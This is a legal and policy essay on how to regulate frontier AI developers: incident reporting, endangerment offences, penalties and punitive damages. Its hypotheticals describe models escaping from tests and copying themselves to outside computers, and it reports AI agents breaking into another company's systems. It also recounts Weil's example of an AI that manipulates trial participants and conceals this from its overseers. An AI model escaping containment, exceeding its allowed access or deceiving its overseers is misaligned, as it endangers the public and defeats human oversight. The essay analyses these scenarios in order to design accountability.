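Many airlines and hospitals follow a related approach called "just culture", which the engineer and lawyer David Marx did much to popularise. Under this approach, the response depends on what kind of choice somebody made. A nurse who misreads a drug label has made an error, and the hospital should console her and improve the label. A nurse who has stopped checking labels, because nothing ever went wrong when she skipped them, has a risky habit. The hospital should coach her and find out why skipping the check came to seem normal. A nurse who knows she may well be giving a fatal dose and gives it anyway is reckless, and the hospital should punish her. In each case, the response should be the same whether or not the patient comes to harm.

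Just culture treats risky habits more leniently than the FAA does. The nurse skips the check on purpose, and a pilot with a similar habit could lose the waiver because the violation was deliberate. The history of the O-rings supports leniency, because people who have come to see a danger as normal no longer notice it, and punishing one of them doesn't change everyone else's habit. However, somebody usually had the power to change the habit. If the nurse skips checks because her manager gives her twice as many patients as she can look after, coaching her doesn't hold the manager responsible.

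### A few companies instead of thousands of pilots

Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, proposes that AI companies learn from aviation. People who catalogue AI incidents rely on media reports, and journalists seldom hear about near-misses. The case for copying aviation's goal is strong, but four differences between AI and aviation make its rules harder to copy.

Pilots are usually on board the planes they fly, so they have a strong reason to avoid accidents even if nobody will punish them. The managers who approve a test at Alder bear only a tiny part of the risk and stand to gain from saving three weeks. If the regulator removes the threat of punishment, those managers have much less reason than a pilot to be careful.

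Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have written an unsigned report about two planes passing too close together. Only a handful of companies could have reported an advanced model escaping from a test, and their rivals could probably guess which one it was.

Controllers and other pilots may notice when a plane strays off course, but the evidence about an AI near-miss is mostly in the developer's own logs. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers are so opaque that verifying safety falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire. If a regulator could never use a company's report, or anything derived from it, against the company, a developer could make itself almost immune by promptly reporting everything.

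Finally, a pilot may make a mistake in seconds, but a company often plans a test for weeks and has several people approve it. An engineer at Alder may type the wrong setting by accident, but the decision to use a live network can hardly be an accident.

Aviation's protections therefore suit a developer's employees better than the developer itself. The engineer who typed the wrong setting is much like a pilot, and she should be able to report the mistake without losing her job. Her company should also get some protection for reporting, but not full immunity. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that European regulators could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. That would be reasonable for honest errors but too generous to a developer that knowingly took an unreasonable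 risk.

Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful about companies' own incentives, arguing that thorough records lower a responsible developer's legal risk. They cite research on nuclear power in which courts and insurers considered both whether an operator met the minimum rules and how well it governed itself. But they also cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where officials and companies followed formal procedures while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A reporting duty can fail in the same way if companies complete the forms without investigating what happened.

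AI developers have so far reported some incidents but not others. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. OpenAI told European regulators in 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems, but LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell them about at least one other incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that once OpenAI's break-in became known, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some of these near-misses had apparently gone unreported because nobody had looked for them, a problem that protecting people who report does not solve.

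### What developers must report now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. LawAI's analysis shows that the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category requires harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An event that hurts nobody counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

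So if Alder's model escaped in California and stopped at the hospital's broken server, Alder might not have to report anything. California officials said in 2026 that the break-in by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Developers file reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the public can't obtain them under California's open-records law. From 2027, Cal OES will publish an anonymised summary every year. LawAI notes that Cal OES may not pass a report to other developers whose models could fail in the same way, although such sharing was much of the purpose of reporting in aviation.

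In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. LawAI points out that the definition was written for AI products rather than the underlying models, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that only affects computer systems might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding, and it is unclear whether near-misses count. The Act may also not apply to models that developers use only internally.

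A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act requires regulators to keep the information they receive confidential, though they may share it with foreign regulators under certain conditions. GovAI adds that European rules do not require an independent investigation.

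New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, much less than in California. Before the law took effect, legislators rewrote much of it to follow California's, so many escapes that injure nobody will probably fall outside it too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a third in Illinois. (All of these laws also provide for fines, which the next section discusses.)

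California's rules may soon change. In November 2026, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that by 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, wants "full incident reporting". LawAI's more specific proposal would require developers to report near-misses, as well as any case where a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by not looking.

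### A rule for near-misses

A regulator could combine the lessons from aviation and just culture into a rule like this.

1. If a safeguard that the developer had tested for the purpose stopped the event, protect the report and require the developer to fix whatever failed.
2. If luck stopped it, ask whether the developer took the risk badly, given what it knew and should have found out. If it made an honest error, protect the report in the same way.
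3. If the developer was negligent, blame it and order changes. Waive the penalty if it reported promptly and this was its first such failure in five years.
4. If the developer was reckless, punish it even if it reported, but less than if it had hidden the event.
5. Punish any developer that hides a near-miss, whatever caused it, and protect employees who report one, unless they were reckless themselves.

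Suppose that, in the version of Alder's test with the separate device, the software fails because of a fault that a year of trials had not revealed. The device cuts the connection, and Alder reports the event two days later. Alder deserves no blame, and the regulator should warn other companies that use the same software. But if the software fails again the next month and Alder dismisses the failure because the device worked, it is doing what NASA did with the O-rings. The regulator should then treat Alder as negligent, even though the device stopped both escapes.

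At Birch, the night staff switch off an alarm because it goes off for no reason several times a week. One night a model escapes and starts copying itself to a supplier's computer, and the copying stops only because the disk is full. Birch reports this promptly. Switching off the alarm was risky, and managers should have noticed that it never rang at night. Birch deserves blame and should have to install an alarm with few enough false alarms that staff will leave it on. Under the rule, Birch pays no fine this time, and the employee who told her manager about the alarm keeps her job.

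Cedar's chief executive reads a memo in which the engineers estimate a 1% chance of a deadly escape, and orders a live test anyway to save three weeks. The model escapes but goes no further because the hospital's server is down for repairs. Cedar reports it the next morning. The regulator should still punish Cedar, because otherwise any developer could knowingly risk other people's lives and avoid punishment by reporting the incident when no one happened to be hurt.

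This may tempt the next company in Cedar's position to stay silent, unless the fine for hiding is above the $500 million calculated earlier. If the engineers who wrote the memo can safely go to the regulator, and this raises the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine of just over $200 million is enough.

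## Penalties that do not wait for harm

Under the rule for near-misses, a regulator punishes Cedar for taking a risk that hurt nobody. Cedar's lawyers would ask which law the company had broken. Legislators have long punished people for creating danger, but they wrote those laws mostly for cars, guns and factories. The newer laws on AI mostly punish something else.

### Danger as an offence

Drunk driving is the most familiar example. In most American states, a prosecutor only has to show that the driver's blood contained at least 0.08% alcohol, whether the road was empty or ran past a school. Legislators decided in advance that driving in that condition is too dangerous, so courts don't have to estimate the danger of each trip. Safety regulation often works the same way. An inspector can fine a factory for leaving the guard off a saw even if nobody has been hurt.

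The law of attempts also punishes people who do no harm, but only if they intended to cause it. *State v. Harbert*, an Oregon case, quotes an official commentary about someone who recklessly smashes a house window with a rock, without knowing whether anyone is inside. If the rock hits nobody, he is not guilty of attempted assault, because a person cannot attempt to be reckless. Alder wanted test results and did not want to kill anyone, so it didn't attempt a crime either.

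The man with the rock is guilty of recklessly endangering another person. This is an endangerment offence, a crime of creating danger, even if no one is injured. The Hawaii State Legislature explains in its commentary that most places used to cover such conduct with separate statutes for particular cases, and that Hawaii followed the Model Penal Code and adopted general offences instead. Section 211.2 of the Code makes it a misdemeanour, or minor crime, to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses the same words.

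### Could a prosecutor charge Alder?

Suppose a prosecutor charges Alder over its quick test, which carried a 1% chance of killing about 40,000 people. The prosecutor has to prove that Alder did something, that its act put or might have put somebody in danger of death or serious injury, and that Alder was reckless. Ordering the test meets the first requirement. The engineers' report is good evidence of recklessness if the managers read it. A company that never looked for the danger would probably escape conviction, because the offence doesn't cover negligence.

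Alder's lawyers would concentrate on the danger. They could argue that Alder had put no particular person in danger, because the average inhabitant of the continent had only a one-in-a-million chance of dying. But the same argument would excuse somebody who fired a gun into a large crowd. If the bullet has a 50% chance of hitting one of 1,000 people, each of them faces a risk of only 1 in 2,000. Under *People v. Graham*, a New York case, a person who recklessly shoots into a crowd commits reckless endangerment even if nobody is injured, so the offence doesn't depend on a high risk to one identifiable person. Alder's 1% is much lower than 50%, but the Colorado court discussed earlier would let the size of the possible harm make up for that.

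Alder would have a better argument if the model had a hidden fault that would have kept it inside the network, as in an earlier example. The answer might then depend on the state. WomensLaw's *707-714 Reckless endangering in the second degree* shows that Hawaii's offence covers someone who "places" another person in danger and omits the words "may place". Colorado's, quoted by Shouse Law Group, requires conduct that creates a substantial risk. Alder could argue in either state that its model never endangered anybody. In Pennsylvania, the prosecutor could reply that the test might have endangered someone, given what the engineers knew. The Oregon court similarly read a statute without the words "may place" to cover potential risks as well as cases in which a particular person was in the way.

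This choice matters even more when experts disagree. A prosecutor must prove every part of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant usually has to show only that their case is more likely than not to be true. Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster at 5%, another says the model could never have escaped, and the jury thinks the first expert has a 60% chance of being right. If "danger" means what the model could actually have done, a civil claim succeeds but a prosecution fails, because a 40% chance that there was no danger leaves reasonable doubt.

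If "danger" means the risk the evidence supported at the time, the experts' disagreement doesn't help Alder nearly as much. That risk was 0.6 × 5% = 3%, or 1,200 expected deaths, and the jury can be sure of that without knowing which expert is right. Similarly, if a hunter shoots at a shape in the bushes while his companions disagree about whether it is a deer or a person, we can know he was reckless without knowing which it was. This seems the better reading for AI, where experts will probably keep disagreeing, but a judge who worries about convicting people on contested science might well reject it.

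There is also very little precedent. The recklessness prosecutions that Just Security cites as guides, including those of Ford and Marjorie Knoller, followed deaths. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, but only after a gunman who had used ChatGPT to help plan a shooting killed two people at a university. Prosecutors also cannot easily treat a developer as an accomplice to its users' crimes. Just Security explains that an accomplice must intend to further the crime, and that knowing about it and not caring is generally not enough. Endangerment requires only recklessness, so it fits a careless developer better, although a court would have to apply it to something quite unlike a gun or a rock.

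### What a lucky gambler deserves

The Model Penal Code allows up to ten years in prison for recklessly killing one person, but only up to one year for recklessly endangering any number of people. If the prosecutor won, Alder's managers would face the same maximum sentence as the man with the rock, which would look strange given that their test carried 400 expected deaths.

*Crime and Culpability* (2009), by the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan with Stephen Morse, argues that people deserve punishment for choosing to impose a risk on others without a good enough reason, whatever happens afterwards. Under this proposal, the law would no longer distinguish killing from endangering. A court would compare the risk the defendant believed he was imposing with his reasons for imposing it. Alder and Birch both accepted a 1% risk to save three weeks, so their managers would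 receive the same sentence. There would also be no minimum probability, so courts would not have to decide whether a small chance of a very large harm counts as "substantial".

Alexander and Ferzan's view is less helpful when a developer hasn't looked closely at the risks. They think negligence is not culpable, so the company that never tested its model would deserve no punishment, and the chief executive who skimmed the report would be culpable only for the one-in-a-million risk he believed he was taking. They also think people deserve punishment only once they believe they have let a risk out of their control, so when a power cut stops Cedar's test, the managers' guilt would depend on whether they could still have called it off. A legislature that adopted these views would give every company another reason not to investigate, although the views are defensible as claims about what individuals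 deserve.

Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, thinks the law should continue to take results into account. He distinguishes attacks from endangerments because an assassin who misses has failed at what he was trying to do, whereas a drunk driver who gets home safely has not. Duff would still let the state punish the driver, but he thinks we can explain why the driving was wrong only by referring to the death it might have caused. In *Criminal Attempts* (1996), he also argues that a lighter sentence for a failed attempt can convey the truth that the victim's survival matters and that the offender should be relieved about it.

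Both sides would therefore allow a court to convict a reckless Alder, but they disagree about how much lighter its sentence should be than Birch's. Duff's argument supports some reduction, but legislators could accept it and still grade endangerment by the size of the danger, punishing a risk to a continent more severely than a risk to one house. New York already does this to a small extent. Endangerment there becomes a felony when the offender creates a grave risk of death and shows a depraved indifference to human life.

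### Rules or lawsuits

A legislature that may punish dangerous conduct before it causes harm could still rely mainly on lawsuits after accidents. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between these approaches.

One factor is whether companies know more about the danger than the regulator does. If they do, Shavell thinks the threat of liability works better, because each company can weigh its own risks and costs, while the regulator has to guess. AI developers do know much more about their models than any government. But they may also have reasons not to find out about the worst dangers, as an earlier section explained, and a regulator can learn a lot if it has the power to demand documents and test the models.

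Another factor is whether the company could pay for the harm. Suppose Birch has $50 billion, and its test has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but Birch can't lose more than it has, so its own expected cost is only $500 million. If waiting three weeks would cost $1 billion, Birch will run the test even though waiting is much cheaper for everyone else. Regulation doesn't depend on Birch having the money, which is probably the strongest reason to prefer it for catastrophic AI risks.

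Shavell also asks whether the company might escape a lawsuit altogether. Victims may not know who harmed them, or the company may have closed before they find out. A hospital that loses its computers to an attack may never learn that an AI model was behind it. Victims may also choose not to sue. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. That was sensible for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry, but it meant no court examined what OpenAI had done.

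The last consideration is cost, which usually favours lawsuits because courts are needed only when something goes wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so inspecting them closely would cost far less than inspecting every restaurant in a large city.

Shavell concluded that society should generally use both lawsuits and rules that apply beforehand, and that seems right for AI too. Lawsuits can deal with the many small harms that regulators would never think of. But for a test like Birch's, the company's limited money and the difficulty of suing it are both reasons to prefer rules.

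### What the AI laws punish

Three American states and the European Union now have laws that can make a frontier developer pay a penalty even if nobody has been harmed.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What the developer must have done | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failed to publish or send a required document, made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failed to report an incident, or broken its own safety framework | 1 January 2026 |
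| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Much the same as in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Much the same, or failed to have an independent audit | 1 January 2027 (audits from 2028) |
| European Union, AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Broken the Act's rules, withheld information or access to a model, or ignored an order, either intentionally or negligently | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

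The American penalties apply to developers that break disclosure rules or their own published commitments. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The developer has to define thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it chooses where to set them. Suppose Alder's framework allowed it to release a model with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Alder could release that model without breaking any of these rules if it published the framework, followed it and honestly summarised the risk.

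The penalty for breaking a framework can still apply to dangerous conduct. If Alder had promised to test models only on sealed networks, the quick test would have broken that promise. But the same rule punishes a company that promises a great deal and falls short, but not one that promises very little, which gives a developer's lawyers good reason to recommend vague promises. The ban on misleading statements is useful because it makes it harder for a company to call a model safe in public when its own staff have estimated otherwise. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

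New York's legislature originally went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a model acting without human control. Alder's release would have broken that rule on the day it happened. The penalty would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, and the state's attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction ordering the developer to stop. The rule would not have covered the quick test, because the bill's definition of "deploy" excluded evaluating a model.

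That ban never took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the ban and contains no provision for injunctions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. California had already weakened its own bill in similar ways. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

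Illinois requires independent safety audits, which the other two states do not. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, the first to require them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, missing an audit is a violation in itself. In a version of the bill from before its final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether the developer has complied with the rules, examine its internal controls, and may have no financial interest in it. Audits make false paperwork riskier, but they don't make dangerous conduct illegal, because an auditor could truthfully report that Alder had fully followed a reckless framework.

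The European law comes closest to punishing developers for the danger itself. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including those that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, says the Commission may fine a developer that negligently fails to do this. The violation is the failure to mitigate the risk, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for an accident or prove that the developer knew of the danger. It could fine a company that never checked for risks, which probably couldn't be prosecuted for endangerment.

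European law is harder to apply to testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from a privacy professionals' association, says that the Act doesn't cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a developer also puts a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use can be exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Alder might therefore have to follow the Act when it uses a powerful new model for its own work. It would argue that a model still under test is not yet in service, and that the research exemption covers the quick test.

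The American laws have a different gap. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they may not cover a developer that trains an equally dangerous model with fewer.

### Proposals for new crimes

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, wants a criminal offence designed for AI companies. A human hacker who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes. But the agents are not legal persons, and convicting a company under American or English law normally requires a human with a guilty mind. Slabe discusses Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as if it were the company's employee, but objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour.

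Slabe's alternative copies a British offence from 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if somebody associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In his version, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could then escape conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions. This puts the burden on the party that has the evidence, and the trial would be mostly about the safeguards.

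The offence would cover Birch but not Alder, because it still requires harm. A legislature could change this by requiring only a danger of serious harm. The prosecution would have to prove, for example, that a model had escaped from a test and could have reached a hospital, and the company would have to show that it had prepared for this properly. But the reversed burden of proof would be harder to defend than it is after a disaster, because the company would have to prove its innocence when nobody had been hurt and the danger itself was in dispute.

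Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, worries about AI agents hiring people online who unknowingly carry out parts of a crime. He proposes that developers face strict liability offences, which require no proof of fault, for public harm and systemic risks. Slabe thinks strict liability suits matters such as missed reporting deadlines, but opposes it for serious crimes. If a court convicted a company that had done everything right, a conviction would no longer show that a company had behaved badly.

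Some critics of the industry think existing laws might be enough, and want to bring cases for reckless endangerment or public nuisance (unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort). They compare AI companies to a builder who uses poor materials for a bridge. They admit that American courts dislike speculating about what might kill people and are more comfortable stopping conduct similar to something that has killed before. Dragging an unwilling passenger into a car chase endangers her, and few judges would hesitate to apply the same rule to a boat chase. Training a new kind of AI model is much less similar to past cases, and a prosecutor who brought charges too early might lose and set a precedent that protects developers.

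All these proposals face the complaint that they are too vague. New York's original bill, which created no crime, was vague too. It didn't define "unreasonable", so a developer could honestly not know whether its release broke the law. Legislators can reduce the problem by naming particular acts. Hawaii's endangerment statute, for example, also makes it an offence to fire a gun intentionally in a populated area. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anybody was in danger, and lawful target ranges are exempt. A similar AI offence could forbid testing, on a live network, any model that can break into computers by itself, with an exception for sealed networks that an inspector has approved. Under such a rule, Alder would have known exactly what it wasn't allowed to do, though the rule would also forbid some harmless tests and would need frequent revision, since dangerous abilities change quickly.

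Slabe's worry about strict liability also applies to harsh penalties for risk, which could make careful companies give up valuable work. A legal defence for companies that took reasonable precautions addresses much of this worry. It works best if a company can find out beforehand whether its precautions are good enough, perhaps by asking the regulator to review a test plan. The law should also count a serious investigation in a company's favour, so that companies aren't penalised for studying their models.

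A regulator can also come to serve the industry it supervises, which is called capture. A few rich companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and officials may hope to work for those companies later. The weakening of the New York and California laws shows that strict penalties can disappear before anyone applies them, though lawmakers may have had reasons other than capture. Barring officials from working for a supervised company for some years after they leave would help, as would publishing the reasons for each decision not to act.

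A broad law also lets officials choose whom they pursue. Nearly everything a frontier developer does creates some risk, so a prosecutor could pursue a company that had annoyed the government and leave its rivals alone. The three American laws make this easier by leaving these civil penalties to the state attorney general. Similar cases can also end differently without any malice. Just Security describes how UPS paid $40 million to settle allegations about shipments for illegal online pharmacies, while FedEx refused to settle similar ones, went to trial and saw prosecutors drop the case after four days. Requiring an independent safety body to examine the evidence before any charge would make favouritism harder, but it would slow urgent cases.

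### Fines, injunctions and pauses

Alder gained $20 billion by releasing its model a year early. A $1 million penalty would take back 0.005% of that. If Alder had worldwide sales of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 7.5% of the gain. Either company could treat such fines as a cost of doing business. Shareholders would pay them, and the managers who made the decision might keep their bonuses. A much larger fine could deter, but a company can't pay more than it has.

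A court can issue an injunction before the danger arises, and its effect doesn't depend on the company's wealth. But an American court deciding whether to grant an injunction before trial normally asks whether irreparable harm is *likely* without it, and harm with a 1% chance of happening isn't likely in the ordinary sense. A statute can set an easier test. Under New York's original bill, the attorney general could have sought an order because the risk was unreasonable, however improbable the disaster. A judge would still need reliable evidence quickly, and the developer would have most of it.

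The European Commission already has a version of this power. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on the company's own computers. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can get all the copies back, so regulators need to act before the company offers it for download.

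A pause is a fitting penalty for a developer that took a risk to save time. Alder avoided a three-week wait by running the quick test. If a regulator orders it to stop comparable work for three weeks, Alder loses roughly the time it gained, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate what that time was worth in money. A six-week pause leaves Alder worse off than if it had used the sealed network. Alder can also use the pause to fix its procedures. The main objection is that rivals keep working, and one of them may be less careful. The regulator can partly address this by pausing only the dangerous kind of work, or by making every developer stop that work until they have all fixed the same fault.

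Courts can combine these measures with a conviction. Slabe points out that a court can place a convicted company on probation and make it run a compliance programme under supervision. This would be useful when a company has a habit, such as ignoring alarms, that a fine wouldn't change.

Frontier developers generally have no licence that a state could revoke, as it can a drunk driver's. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains little more than names, addresses and owners, and the penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. These requirements create a register more than a licensing system, because neither law allows the state to reject a developer for being dangerous.

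A real licence would let a regulator stop a developer that had repeatedly taken reckless risks, without having to win a criminal trial each time. But revoking it would cut off hospitals, businesses and perhaps the government from models they use every day, so officials might never dare to do it. A regulator could make a threat that Alder would believe if it had smaller penalties available, such as suspending permission for live-network tests while leaving existing products alone.

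## Damages that count the catastrophe that did not happen

Some legal scholars would rather use private lawsuits than fines, orders and licences to make AI developers careful. Those tools depend on officials who are willing to use them, whereas a lawsuit only needs an injured person and a lawyer. But courts normally award compensation for harm that has happened, and nobody could pay compensation for the worst harms that AI might cause.

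Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes a way around this. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, a court would make the developer pay damages for both the small harm and the risk of the catastrophe.

### What compensation leaves out

Suppose Alder releases an AI agent with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1,000 trillion catastrophe, equivalent to 200 million deaths at the earlier figure of $5 million per death. The expected loss is $1 billion, but Alder can lose no more than the $50 billion it owns, so the risk adds only $50,000 to what it expects to pay.

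Even the $50,000 figure depends on the courts surviving the catastrophe, and Weil notes in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, that they might not. Judges may also reduce the damages further. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they think "enormous" liability is unfair.

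### How Weil would set the award

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part and doesn't tell its human overseers. Some participants become very ill and sue. The harm is limited, but a system that deceives people to fill a drug trial might do much worse with a more ambitious goal. Its developer couldn't have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way.

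The court would then take four steps.

1. Award the participants ordinary compensation.
2. Ask whether the failure is connected with a risk of some catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.
3. Estimate the expected loss from that catastrophe, using what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
4. Add that amount as punitive damages, which are damages beyond what compensates the victim, and divide it among the people injured.

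Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a numerical example. If 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, they receive $10 million in total compensation. If releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk was $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that gives each another $20 million.

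His fuller formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), gives each plaintiff punitive damages of

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ).

Here *N* is the expected loss from catastrophes that nobody could pay for. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensation expected to result from the developer's conduct. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of this figure over all injuries for which the developer could pay. A patient deceived by the agent would receive more than one harmed because the agent misread a dosage table, since preventing deception probably does more to prevent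 a catastrophe.

### Why the award must be $100 billion

Suppose there is a 1% chance that Alder's agent will cause the drug-trial injuries and that the case will reach court, and no chance of any other lawsuit. Alder should then expect to owe 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, in compensation. If the case does arise, the formula gives total punitive damages of

$1 billion × ($10 million ÷ $100,000) = $100 billion.

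The award is a hundred times the expected loss because Alder has a 99% chance of paying nothing. A 1% chance of paying $100 billion costs Alder $1 billion on average, which equals the expected loss it imposed on other people. If the court awarded only $1 billion, Alder would expect to pay $10 million and could ignore 99% of the expected loss.

Weil isn't entirely consistent about this. He defines *C*ₜ as expected compensation, but then says that estimating it mostly means finding out how much harm the system has actually done. Measured that way, *C*ₜ would be $10 million here and the award would fall to $1 billion. His $2 billion example has the same problem unless the lawsuit was certain to happen. The larger award fits his stated aim better, because he wants developers to expect to pay for all the harm they expect to cause.

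### When the company cannot pay

Alder has only $50 billion, so a $100 billion award would bankrupt it and leave half the award unpaid. The award's expected cost to Alder is therefore 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. If removing the risk costs $700 million, Alder will still prefer to leave the risk in place. Even so, the threat of punitive damages has raised Alder's expected cost for the catastrophic risk from $50,000 to $500 million.

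The improvement is so large because the lawsuit is 10,000 times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil explains that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that sum if there are ten. If Alder's agent had only a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $100 trillion, but Alder's expected cost from it would be only $500,000.

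Weil also wants legislatures to require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay up to $50 billion once Alder's own money runs out. The insurer's expected payout is $500 million, so it will charge at least that much. Alder now bears the full $1 billion, half as a premium and half as the risk of losing everything it owns.

Developers also pay the premium before any accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release a model will be those that most underestimate its danger. An overconfident chief executive may dismiss a 1% chance of a lawsuit but still has to pay the premium. Under Weil's plan, a developer can't release a model unless it finds insurance it can afford or has enough capital to cover itself.

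Insurers don't currently sell nearly enough cover. Weil said on AXRP that, as he understands it, policies reach about $10 billion. Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that even a company with several large policies has at most $20 billion of cover. An extra $20 billion would let Alder pay $70 billion of the $100 billion. Some American states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so their legislators would have to change that rule.

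Investors might provide some of the missing money. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive high yearly payments from the developer, but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. The fund would equal at most 0.5% of the award against Alder, though Reti and Weil think the market could grow to several billion dollars.

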